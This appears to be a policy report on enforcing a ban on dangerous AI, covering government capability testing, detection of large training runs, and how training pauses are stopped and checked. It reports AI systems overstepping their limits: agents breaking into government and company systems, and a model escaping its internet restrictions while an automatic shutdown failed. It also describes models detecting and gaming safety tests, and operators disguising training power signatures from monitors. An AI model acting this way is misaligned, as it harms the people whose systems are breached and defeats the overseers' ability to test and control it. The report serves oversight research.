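With hundreds of tasks, the sampling error is small, and GLM-5.2 is clearly weaker than Mythos Preview at cyberattacks. Ranking the two strongest American models is harder, because Mythos Preview is well ahead on ExploitBench but GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead on CTF-Archive.

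To give each model one overall score, CAISSI uses a method from school examinations. It assumes that each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 sets of tasks. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it solves that task about 91 per cent of the time. By this measure GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In a separate calculation for cyber skills, it was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

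Z.ai had earlier placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISSI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a software test of its own that hadn't leaked into anyone's training data. Scores on public tests can be too high because a model may have seen the answers in training.

Small choices by the tester mattered here too. CAISSI used a short instruction that Z.ai recommends for mathematics questions, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. For the capability tests, it turned off the American models' outer safety filters but did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. AISI counts every token equally, while CAISSI counts output in full, new input at 23 per cent and total input at 2 per cent, so an expert witness would need the logs to compare a limit of one million tokens at CAISSI with one at AISI.

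AISI also tested GLM-5.2, and the two governments' findings broadly agree. In AISI's tests, the model matched Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks, so it was 4 to 7 months behind the leaders, depending on the test.

CAISSI's assessment of another Chinese model is easier to dispute. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISSI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American leaders, while DeepSeek claimed rough parity with two recent American models. CAISSI also found a widening gap between the countries, whereas an index by the independent firm Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one. The Decoder adds that CAISSI "likely has its own political agenda". A Chinese company fighting a ban in an American court would make the same argument, and the best answer would be a second tester with no stake in the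 result.

### When the tasks run out

Another limit is that all four models in the table score above 97 per cent in mathematics, so that test can no longer distinguish between them.

AISI's narrow cyber suite is also close to the limit of what it can measure. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the cap. AISI keeps the cap partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. The human data is also limited, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. METR, an American non-profit that measures time horizons for software work, reached a similar limit in May 2026, when it said its measurements above 16 hours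 were unreliable with its current tasks.

A test's ceiling is a serious problem when the legal line is far above it, as it is in every definition of superintelligence. A test with a 12-hour maximum can't distinguish a system that could work alone for a week from one that could outwit a government. The ceiling does no harm if the line is below it, because a model that solves every task has plainly crossed the line.

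Testers can build harder tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a suite of 226 challenges based on real systems, of which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. The 140 challenges that Astra did not solve leave room to measure more capable systems. But Irregular did this work with OpenAI, so a state that relied on the suite would be getting its test from the industry it was policing.

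Changing the tasks also makes new results hard to compare with old ones. AISI first reported a 73 per cent success rate for Mythos Preview on expert-level cyber tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the institute's later figure as 68.6 per cent. A change of tasks or of checkpoint may explain the difference, which hardly matters for research but would decide whether the model was legal if the law set its limit at 70 per cent.

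### Models that recognise a test

Some models can detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the finding to the group Neo Research and names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

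If a model holds back during a test, its score is too low. If it behaves well only when it detects a test, a finding that it is safe is worth little. A model that cheats gets credit without doing the task, so its score is too high. A score is therefore a lower bound on capability only if someone has read the record of the successful attempts and confirmed that they were real. That work takes skilled people, and it grows with every extra attempt.

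Testers keep some tasks secret so that developers can't train on them. Under a ban, this secrecy would conflict with a defendant's right to see the evidence. A court could let an independent expert examine the tasks in private, as courts do with trade secrets, but a company facing dissolution would push for fuller access.

Realistic tests are dangerous too. AISI gives agents access to the open internet and turns off some safety filters, because an attacker might do both. On 28 July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. Agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. An agency enforcing a capability ban would have to run systems banned as too dangerous, with safeguards turned off.

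### Who should have to prove it?

Because of these errors, a positive result is far stronger evidence than a negative one. If testers confirm from the logs that a model took over a network in six of ten attempts, the company can dispute how realistic the network was, but not that the model took it over. If a model fails every attempt, the tester may have used too few tokens, the wrong instructions or an old checkpoint. For the wide range of results between clear success and unexplained failure, the decision depends on whether the government or the company has the burden of proof.

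Many people who want strict rules say that developers should have to prove their systems safe, much as drug companies must satisfy a regulator before selling a medicine. The developer has the weights, the training records and the engineers who know how to get the best performance from the model, and it keeps the profit if things go well. If the state had to prove danger instead, the developer would benefit from whatever regulators didn't know.

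Few companies publish anything that would meet such a burden. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study in which the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. Only 31 models had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine models had one by launch. The companies may have run tests without publishing the results.

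The objection is that a developer cannot prove a model is unable to do something, because every test in this field gives at best a lower bound on ability. A strict regulator would therefore ban every covered model, including harmless ones, while a lenient one would accept reassuring paperwork instead of proof. The burden would also fall hardest on small developers. Nor could a company clear itself by showing that it never trained the forbidden skill. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks that cyberattack skills increasingly come as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy.

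Supporters can answer that drug regulators don't demand proof of zero risk either, but require specified trials and then make a judgement. A developer could likewise have to show that its model stays well below the forbidden level on tests that the state chooses. The state has to choose them because a developer that needs a low score could get one by setting a small budget for the test. Companies do sometimes report bad news about themselves, as when OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability under its own safety framework. But that declaration led to tighter controls and a launch, and a company would be much less forthcoming if the same declaration led to a ban and a prison sentence.

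The burden of proof should depend on what the state wants to do. A company that asks permission to start or continue a large run should have to justify it, because a mistaken approval may be irreversible. To imprison someone, the state should have to prove both the system's ability and the defendant's recklessness beyond reasonable doubt, and a positive test result with complete logs could prove the ability. For permissions, AISI's figures suggest how far below the forbidden level an agency should act. If the expensive test finds seven times the ability that the cheap one does, an agency that can afford only the cheap test should act at one seventh of the level it wants to prevent. That margin would have to widen over time, since newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did.

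## Can a government see a large training run?

Testers can examine only models they know about. A compute threshold lets officials step in earlier, during training, but only if someone reports the run or they find it themselves. The largest runs are hard to hide today because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity for weeks. A run at a lower threshold needs proportionally less equipment, so it is easier to hide. Of the four jurisdictions, only the European Union requires developers to report a run because of its size.

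### What a run leaves behind

A developer first has to get the chips. Nvidia designs most of them and very few companies can manufacture them, so invoices, shipping papers and export licences record where many of the new ones go. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks: TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines.

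When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, the company has a contract, payment records and account logs. It knows how many chips the customer used and for how long, but it may not know what the customer did with them.

Planning permits, a grid connection and cooling equipment that anyone can photograph can all reveal the data centre itself. Its network is also distinctive, because thousands of chips combine their results about once a second during training. This requires very fast links, and whoever sells the switches can guess the purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that data centres use many other specialised components, and that their suppliers' documents could reveal a hidden site. A large site also needs electricians, guards and engineers, any of whom may disclose its existence.

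The chip seller, the cloud company and the electricity supplier don't see how many operations a training run uses, so an agency would have to demand records from all three and work out the total.

### Chips, days and megawatts

Analysts often measure computing capacity in units of the H100, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. Its rated speed is about 10^15 operations a second, and a large run might achieve 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10^14. At that speed, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^19 useful operations a day. A run of 10^25 operations therefore takes about 290,000 chip-days, or 29 days on 10,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the site needs about 14 megawatts (MW). Over the 29 days, it uses about as much electricity as 45,000 British homes.

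The table repeats the calculation for limits ten times higher and ten times lower, and for a developer willing to wait a year.

| Operations | Chip-days | Chips for a 29-day run | Power | Chips for a one-year run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2.9 million | 100,000 | 140 MW | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| 10^25 | 290,000 | 10,000 | 14 MW | 790 | 1.1 MW |
| 10^24 | 29,000 | 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 79 | 0.1 MW |

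Companies now train models quickly because rivals would overtake a model that took a year to train. If a ban had stopped those rivals, a developer violating it could train for longer on fewer chips. That run could still exceed a compute threshold, which limits chips multiplied by time, but it would be harder to detect because most of what an outsider can see depends only on the number of chips.

### Looking from outside

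Koopmanschap and Barten calculated how much the external signs of a site weaken as it gets smaller. They assume about 1 kilowatt per chip, so their power figures are slightly lower than those in the table.

A site with 10,000 chips has large cooling towers or water chillers. These look unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres, since only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of air-cooled chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and a site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single study with a small sample. Intelligence agencies may do better.

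A search for smaller sites also takes in more data centres that are not doing banned training. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A team that visited five sites a week would need about 15 months to cover 335 and 38 years to cover 10,000. Electricity records narrow the search only for large sites, because millions of ordinary businesses draw about 0.1 MW.

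These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think sites near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A month-long run of 10^25 operations, which draws 14 MW, is therefore only just large enough to find from the air, and a month-long run of 10^24 is far too small.

Once officials know about a site, a power meter could help them work out what it is doing. Training chips alternate between computing, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less, so the site's consumption rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that detects this rhythm and follows it when it drifts because parts overheat or slow down. Using a meter outside the operator's control that took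 two readings a second, the software recognised at least 96 per cent of training runs within five minutes, with a false alarm in 1 per cent of cases.

An operator can disguise the rhythm. The most effective method that Kimpson and colleagues tried hid the run in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the software still detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same quality by 93 to 267 per cent. If that held at full scale, the 29-day run would take 56 to 106 days, giving the software many more chances to detect it.

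However, all the power data came from a simulation, and other machinery with a similar cycle can trigger the alarm. The day-long test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, so an agency monitoring 1,000 innocent sites would wrongly suspect about one a day. It would also have to install faster meters, because ordinary business meters record consumption far too infrequently, every 15 or 30 minutes. The faster meters would help the agency monitor sites it already knows about, but not find others.

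### Who has to report a run?

The AI Act's two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can start before a run passes 10^25 operations. It also runs from when "it becomes known that" the model will reach that threshold, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. If developers could wait until two weeks after crossing the threshold, a month-long run would often end before the Commission was notified. Developers can know early that they will cross it because they plan training and allocate compute in advance, according to the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*).

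The duty covers training wherever the chips are, but only if the model is intended for the European market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that includes models offered over the internet and models used internally, if the internal use is essential for providing a service to others or affects people's rights in the Union. The duty would probably not apply to a company that trained a model abroad and used it only there, for its own research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

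Post-training by a different company is another gap. A company that modifies an existing model normally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If training the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, another company could add 1.9 × 10^25, almost twice the notification threshold, without having to notify anyone. Such a rule spares small firms paperwork, but a ban could not include it.

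Developers must document their compute and energy use and give the European Commission the records on request. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information and access to models and to impose fines, though it prefers to begin with talks with the company, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. It can also classify a model that nobody reported, if it learns of it. The AI Act doesn't require data centres or cloud companies to report training, so the Commission would have to learn of a hidden run some other way. Under separate energy rules, European data centres of 500 kilowatts or more, enough for about 350 H100-class chips, report their consumption once a year. Those reports don't show what the chips were computing, and they arrive long after a month-long run has ended.

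The United States briefly had a wider reporting duty. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report it. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also enforces export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified, according to the law firm Covington. In September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent version in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Its legal basis was the executive order and the Defense Production Act, according to Steptoe's *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters*.

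Under the proposal, companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, and the bureau would have sent follow-up questions, giving it time to act before a run began. But the reporting threshold for clusters was high. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives it as 10^20 operations a second, the rated speed of about 100,000 H100s. The owner of a cluster of 90,000 H100s would not have had to report it, and could have completed a run of 10^25 operations in just over three days.

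President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The bureau had not finished its rule, and in February 2026 FR Tracker, an unofficial site that follows federal regulations, still listed it as a proposal. The administration has not replaced it with another general reporting duty. California uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers must publish safety plans and report certain serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to announce a training run.

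British law doesn't require anyone to report a training run or a cluster. AISI hears about new models from companies that choose to tell it. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would bring most data centres of 1 MW or more under a regulator, but it deals with outages and cyberattacks. The ControlAI draft would create a register of large compute customers, which would be the first British duty that could reveal a run.

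Chinese officials probably know more about data centres than about the training runs inside them. New projects that would use more than about 5 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average load of roughly 0.6 MW, need an energy review, and state companies run the grid. Since 2022, the national "East Data, West Computing" programme has steered data centres towards eight hub regions. The industry ministry wants to give computing resources common identifiers so that customers can send jobs to whichever centre has idle chips. Officials could then see jobs that pass through a public platform, but a company that trains a model on its own cluster doesn't need to use one. The CAC registers generative AI services before their public launch, by which time training is over.

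| Jurisdiction | Rule | What it covers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notification above 10^25 operations | Training, for models bound for the EU market | The Commission, starting with talks |
| US | 2023 order and 2024 proposal | Training above 10^26, and clusters of about 100,000 chips | Nobody, since the order has gone and the rule never took effect |
| US | Export licences and shipping records | Sales abroad | Commerce Department investigators |
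| UK | None | Nothing | Nobody |
| China | Energy reviews and computing platforms | Data centres | Planning and industry officials |

### Following chips and cloud customers

American export records are the best existing source on where chips go, but they don't cover domestic sales, such as those from Nvidia to a data centre in Texas, and they are a poor guide to what happens after a chip reaches its first foreign buyer. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes a common smuggling method in which a shell company legally imports chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Some consignments contain 10,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10^25 operations in 29 days.

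The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require chipmakers to verify the location of exported chips and report suspected diversion to the government. A House committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the same month prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China. On 3 December, the last senator whose consent the sponsors needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill.

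Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) lists inspections of the premises, sworn statements from companies, and signals from the chips themselves as possible proof of location. A sworn statement proves little if it comes from a shell company that is about to vanish. The signal method is harder to cheat. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures the round-trip delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur but is in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least about 25 milliseconds to reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur.

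The industry has given mixed accounts of whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require certain foreign cloud companies to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

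Location checks would help a government that had banned large runs abroad or wanted to keep chips from reaching a hidden site. They would not show whether a chip in a permitted place was training a forbidden model. The bill also gives no power to switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to check that licence before connecting.

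Chips can also stay in a permitted location while customers the export controls are meant to exclude use them remotely. Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of buying them. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals, and the White House has added provisions on overseas data centres to another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 17 November the department announced a blunter measure, limits on chip shipments to Southeast Asian countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. In January 2024 it had proposed a direct check that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The Biden administration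 left office without finishing that rule, which would not have applied to American customers, who train most of the leading models.

### How governments heard about the 2026 incidents

Reporting duties depend on companies knowing what their systems are doing and disclosing it promptly. In 2026, AI agents broke into other people's computers during tests or internal work in a series of incidents that give some idea of how long this can take. The Australian case is the best documented, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out by date, and Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) adds the meeting on 1 September.

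| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieves non-public files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach during a review of past tests and training |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister and does not mention it |
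| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips |
| 11 September | Government staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and tell the national cyber security centre |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears, nine days after the email |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach in New York |

OpenAI took about 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. It told ITPro (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*) that it spent those 29 days "validating and investigating the facts". In the same time, 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10^25 operations. A legal deadline could shorten the wait between discovery and reporting, and a staffed office to receive reports would have saved several more days in Canberra. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI did not know about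 the breach.

American agencies learned of similar activity in much the same way. OpenAI's agents tried and failed to get into the Education Department's website over the summer, used login details found online to reach public Census Bureau data, and posted public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission on another site. OpenAI said in late September that it had told the agencies "in recent weeks", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. Transluce, an outside AI research laboratory, reported the attempt on the Education Department and, according to CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*, traced rogue activity back to at least March. Google confirmed only on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission in May.

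*OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* (Metz, Stone and Bleiberg) reports that OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations and expects its review to last for months. An unauthorised training run is easier to notice than one misbehaving agent, since somebody has to pay for the chips. But these companies were eventually willing to report, and a company breaking a ban would not be.

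### Does concentration make compute easy to watch?

Supporters of compute rules argue, with good evidence, that a government doesn't need to search the world, because so few companies make the chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them, without a government's power to demand records. Koopmanschap and Barten think that states could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, and that this would still work as the compute threshold fell, because each chip would have its own record however small the run. States would then need to search only for chips that people already had when the rules began.

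That existing stock is the main difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, but estimate that about a million would be unaccounted for. If those were all H100-class chips, they could support 100 simultaneous month-long runs of 10^25 operations. They are surely not in one place, and many probably belong to small firms with nothing to hide, but a ban fails if one group assembles 10,000 of them. Smuggling adds to the total. Transformer cites a *Financial Times* finding that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in three months. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that is about 33,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^25 operations in nine days.

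A developer can also spread a run over several sites. Ten buildings with 1,000 chips each would draw about 1.4 MW apiece, and none would stand out on a satellite image. Training this way is slower and harder to engineer because results have to travel between cities, but the methods are improving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors should track chips rather than data centres, noting that even 5,000 H100s need only about 6 MW. Whistleblowers and chip records can still expose a divided run, and dividing it may make a leak more likely because more landlords and technicians are involved.

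Governments differ in what they can learn about training runs abroad. The United States has some leverage over foreign sites because it controls exports of the chips they use. The EU can ask about any model a developer wants to sell in Europe. Britain has neither advantage, so a British company could rent chips in Norway without the British government having a record of it. In China, detection depends partly on whether officials want to know, since a company training on smuggled chips may be doing what the state would like.

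The objection that smaller runs will be enough gets stronger with time. Even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress in Barnett's range, in two years about 1,100 H100s drawing 1.6 MW will be able to match, within a month, a run that takes 10^25 operations today. If new chips by then do twice as much work for the same power, the site will need only 0.8 MW. On these figures, finding the building from outside works only for the next year or two, and perhaps not at all if the developer is willing to train for longer on fewer chips.

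The better course is to register hardware now, while most owners are known and have little reason to hide, and to set the registration threshold far below the size of a banned run. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of proposals. The American proposal of 2024 would have started at clusters about 6,000 times larger. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations and 50 years to perform 10^25, so anyone evading the ban would have to combine dozens of unregistered clusters to finish a 10^24 run within a month. The drawback is that universities, hospitals and small companies would have to register equipment worth about half a million dollars, and somebody would have to check the entries.

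## How is a training run stopped, and how is the stop checked?

After officials find a forbidden run, someone has to end it and show that it has not restarted. Stopping the jobs is quick. Engineers save the state of a run often, about every hour in many cases, because chips fail, so a company that stops without warning loses only the work since the last save. The hard decisions are what to do with the saved copies, the other work that uses the same model, and the thousands of idle chips.

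OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training in 2026, after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. These pauses are good evidence of what a stop involves, although both companies wanted to stop and chose the terms themselves.

### What has to stop

Stopping a training run requires a working shutdown mechanism and staff who know when to use it. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training at OpenAI got past the limits on its internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet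 curbs*, the failure caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped. A month earlier, OpenAI had told its teams to pause any activity that triggered a top-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

The extra computing was trivial, because 10,000 chips perform about 3.6 × 10^22 operations in two and a half hours, less than half a per cent of a 10^25 run. But a regulator would be foolish to rely on an untested switch, and could ask the company to test it before an emergency by stopping a harmless run on demand.

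The next step is to secure the checkpoints. For a model with 200 billion weights, the weights take up about 400 gigabytes. A full checkpoint, from which training can resume exactly where it left off, also holds two running averages for every weight and comes to about 2.4 terabytes. An inspector can record a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, without reading the weights. The company could then encrypt the checkpoints with a key split between itself and the regulator, so that neither can open them alone. Encryption does not secure copies that engineers have already made, which is part of the deletion problem that Barnett calls unsolved. Abandoning a model does not remove its checkpoints either. OpenAI will not resume training the model from the September incident and plans a fresh run, but its staff could still use the old checkpoints unless it deletes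 them.

The order must also specify which related work stops. Fine-tuning is an obvious candidate, and so is internal use, which OpenAI suspended for its long-running model in July. If the order stops evaluation too, the government loses its best way of learning about the model whose training it halted.

AI companies use many of their chips to answer customers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and used 44 per cent of its compute for inference. An order that stopped training but not inference would leave about 220,000 chips running. If the company diverted 5 per cent of them to training, and each was as fast as an H100, it could complete a run of 10^25 operations in 26 days.

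### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

| Pause | What stopped | What went on | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment; the largest planned reinforcement learning run; some use of frontier models in research clusters | Smaller training runs and evaluations, other research, customer products | Two weeks for the deployment models; until 28 August for the largest run |
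| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models, though the exact scope is unclear | Work on less capable models | Until 1 October |
| Anthropic, summer | Cyber tests of pre-release models; higher-risk training environments | Other training environments | Several weeks for most environments; longer for some |

Each company made these decisions itself, whereas the US government issued the export directive against Anthropic in June. OpenAI "voluntarily informed" the White House when it delayed Astra, a White House official told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In February, Anthropic weakened its earlier commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them.

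OpenAI's summer pause began after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, on 20 July OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, which packages programs to run on many machines. It also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then went through the remaining workloads one at a time. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that customer products and smaller training runs continued.

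The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on models "intended for deployment". But OpenAI acknowledges that the model behind the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that was never meant for release. A stop order with the same wording would not have covered that model; only OpenAI's separate restrictions on its research clusters could have. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the largest run had restarted four days earlier under stricter security, while some smaller experiments remained on hold. The new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitors.

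The scope of the September pause is harder to determine. OpenAI paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. If "with tool-use" applies to all three activities, pre-training could have continued, because a model in pre-training doesn't use tools. Most newspapers read the sentence as covering all training. When OpenAI announced the restart, it mentioned only reinforcement learning and internal inference, which fits the narrower reading. A company contesting a stop order would surely argue for the narrower reading.

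The length of the pause is uncertain for a similar reason. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives OpenAI's figure of 11 days, which fits a start on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the affected run. OpenAI decided on the wider pause later and announced it on 25 September, so other work may have stopped for as little as six days. Work restarted on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. In the 22 days between the restart and the announcement, about 13,000 H100s could have completed a run of 10^25 operations.

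*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". To test that confidence, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. This was a serious test, but neither The Tribune nor The Straits Times mentions any outside approval of the restart.

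Anthropic stopped smaller pieces of its work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in simulated settings called environments, and a company can withdraw the risky ones while the run continues with the rest. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how it paused higher-risk environments for pre-release models and built a classifier (a program that flags suspicious behaviour) to monitor them. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still awaiting manual review. Anthropic also paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, the analyst Zvi Mowshowitz writes that neither company came close to a full pause and that each stopped only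 the parts it could not trust.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each had a researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, but they assessed its monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July. METR has also been investigating Anthropic's incidents. Neither assignment was to confirm that training had stopped. tbreak reports that Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release".

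### How an inspector could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists six largely independent approaches to checking what AI chips are doing. They rely on the chips, on separate monitoring devices or on people. Much of the technology does not yet exist or has never been tested against someone determined to cheat. The table sorts the main methods by how soon an inspector could use them to check a stop.

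| Method | Ready? | What it would show | Trade secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | Now | What staff and systems do from day to day | Anything an employee can see |
| Declarations checked against logs | Now, if the operator cooperates | Whether declared jobs account for the chips' time | Size, timing and purpose of projects |
| A meter on the power supply | Now | Whether the chips are off | Almost none |
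| Power rhythm and network traffic | Prototype | Whether busy chips are doing pre-training | Scale and timing of runs |
| Re-running samples of work | Prototype | Whether declared work really happened | Weights, code and data |
| Records signed by the chips | Not built | What each chip was doing | Few, if chips report only broad categories |

The closest existing equivalent to a resident inspector is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic gives "compute or training information" as an example of what it can't publish for commercial reasons. An inspector would need that information to confirm a stop, and would have to report on it without disclosing it.

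AI companies restrict even the evaluators they admit voluntarily. In OpenAI's summer pilot, staff accompanied the two researchers, who used company devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary that OpenAI could redact. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* adds that negotiators have discussed barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Anthropic says evaluators it has worked with before control what they publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve the whole text.

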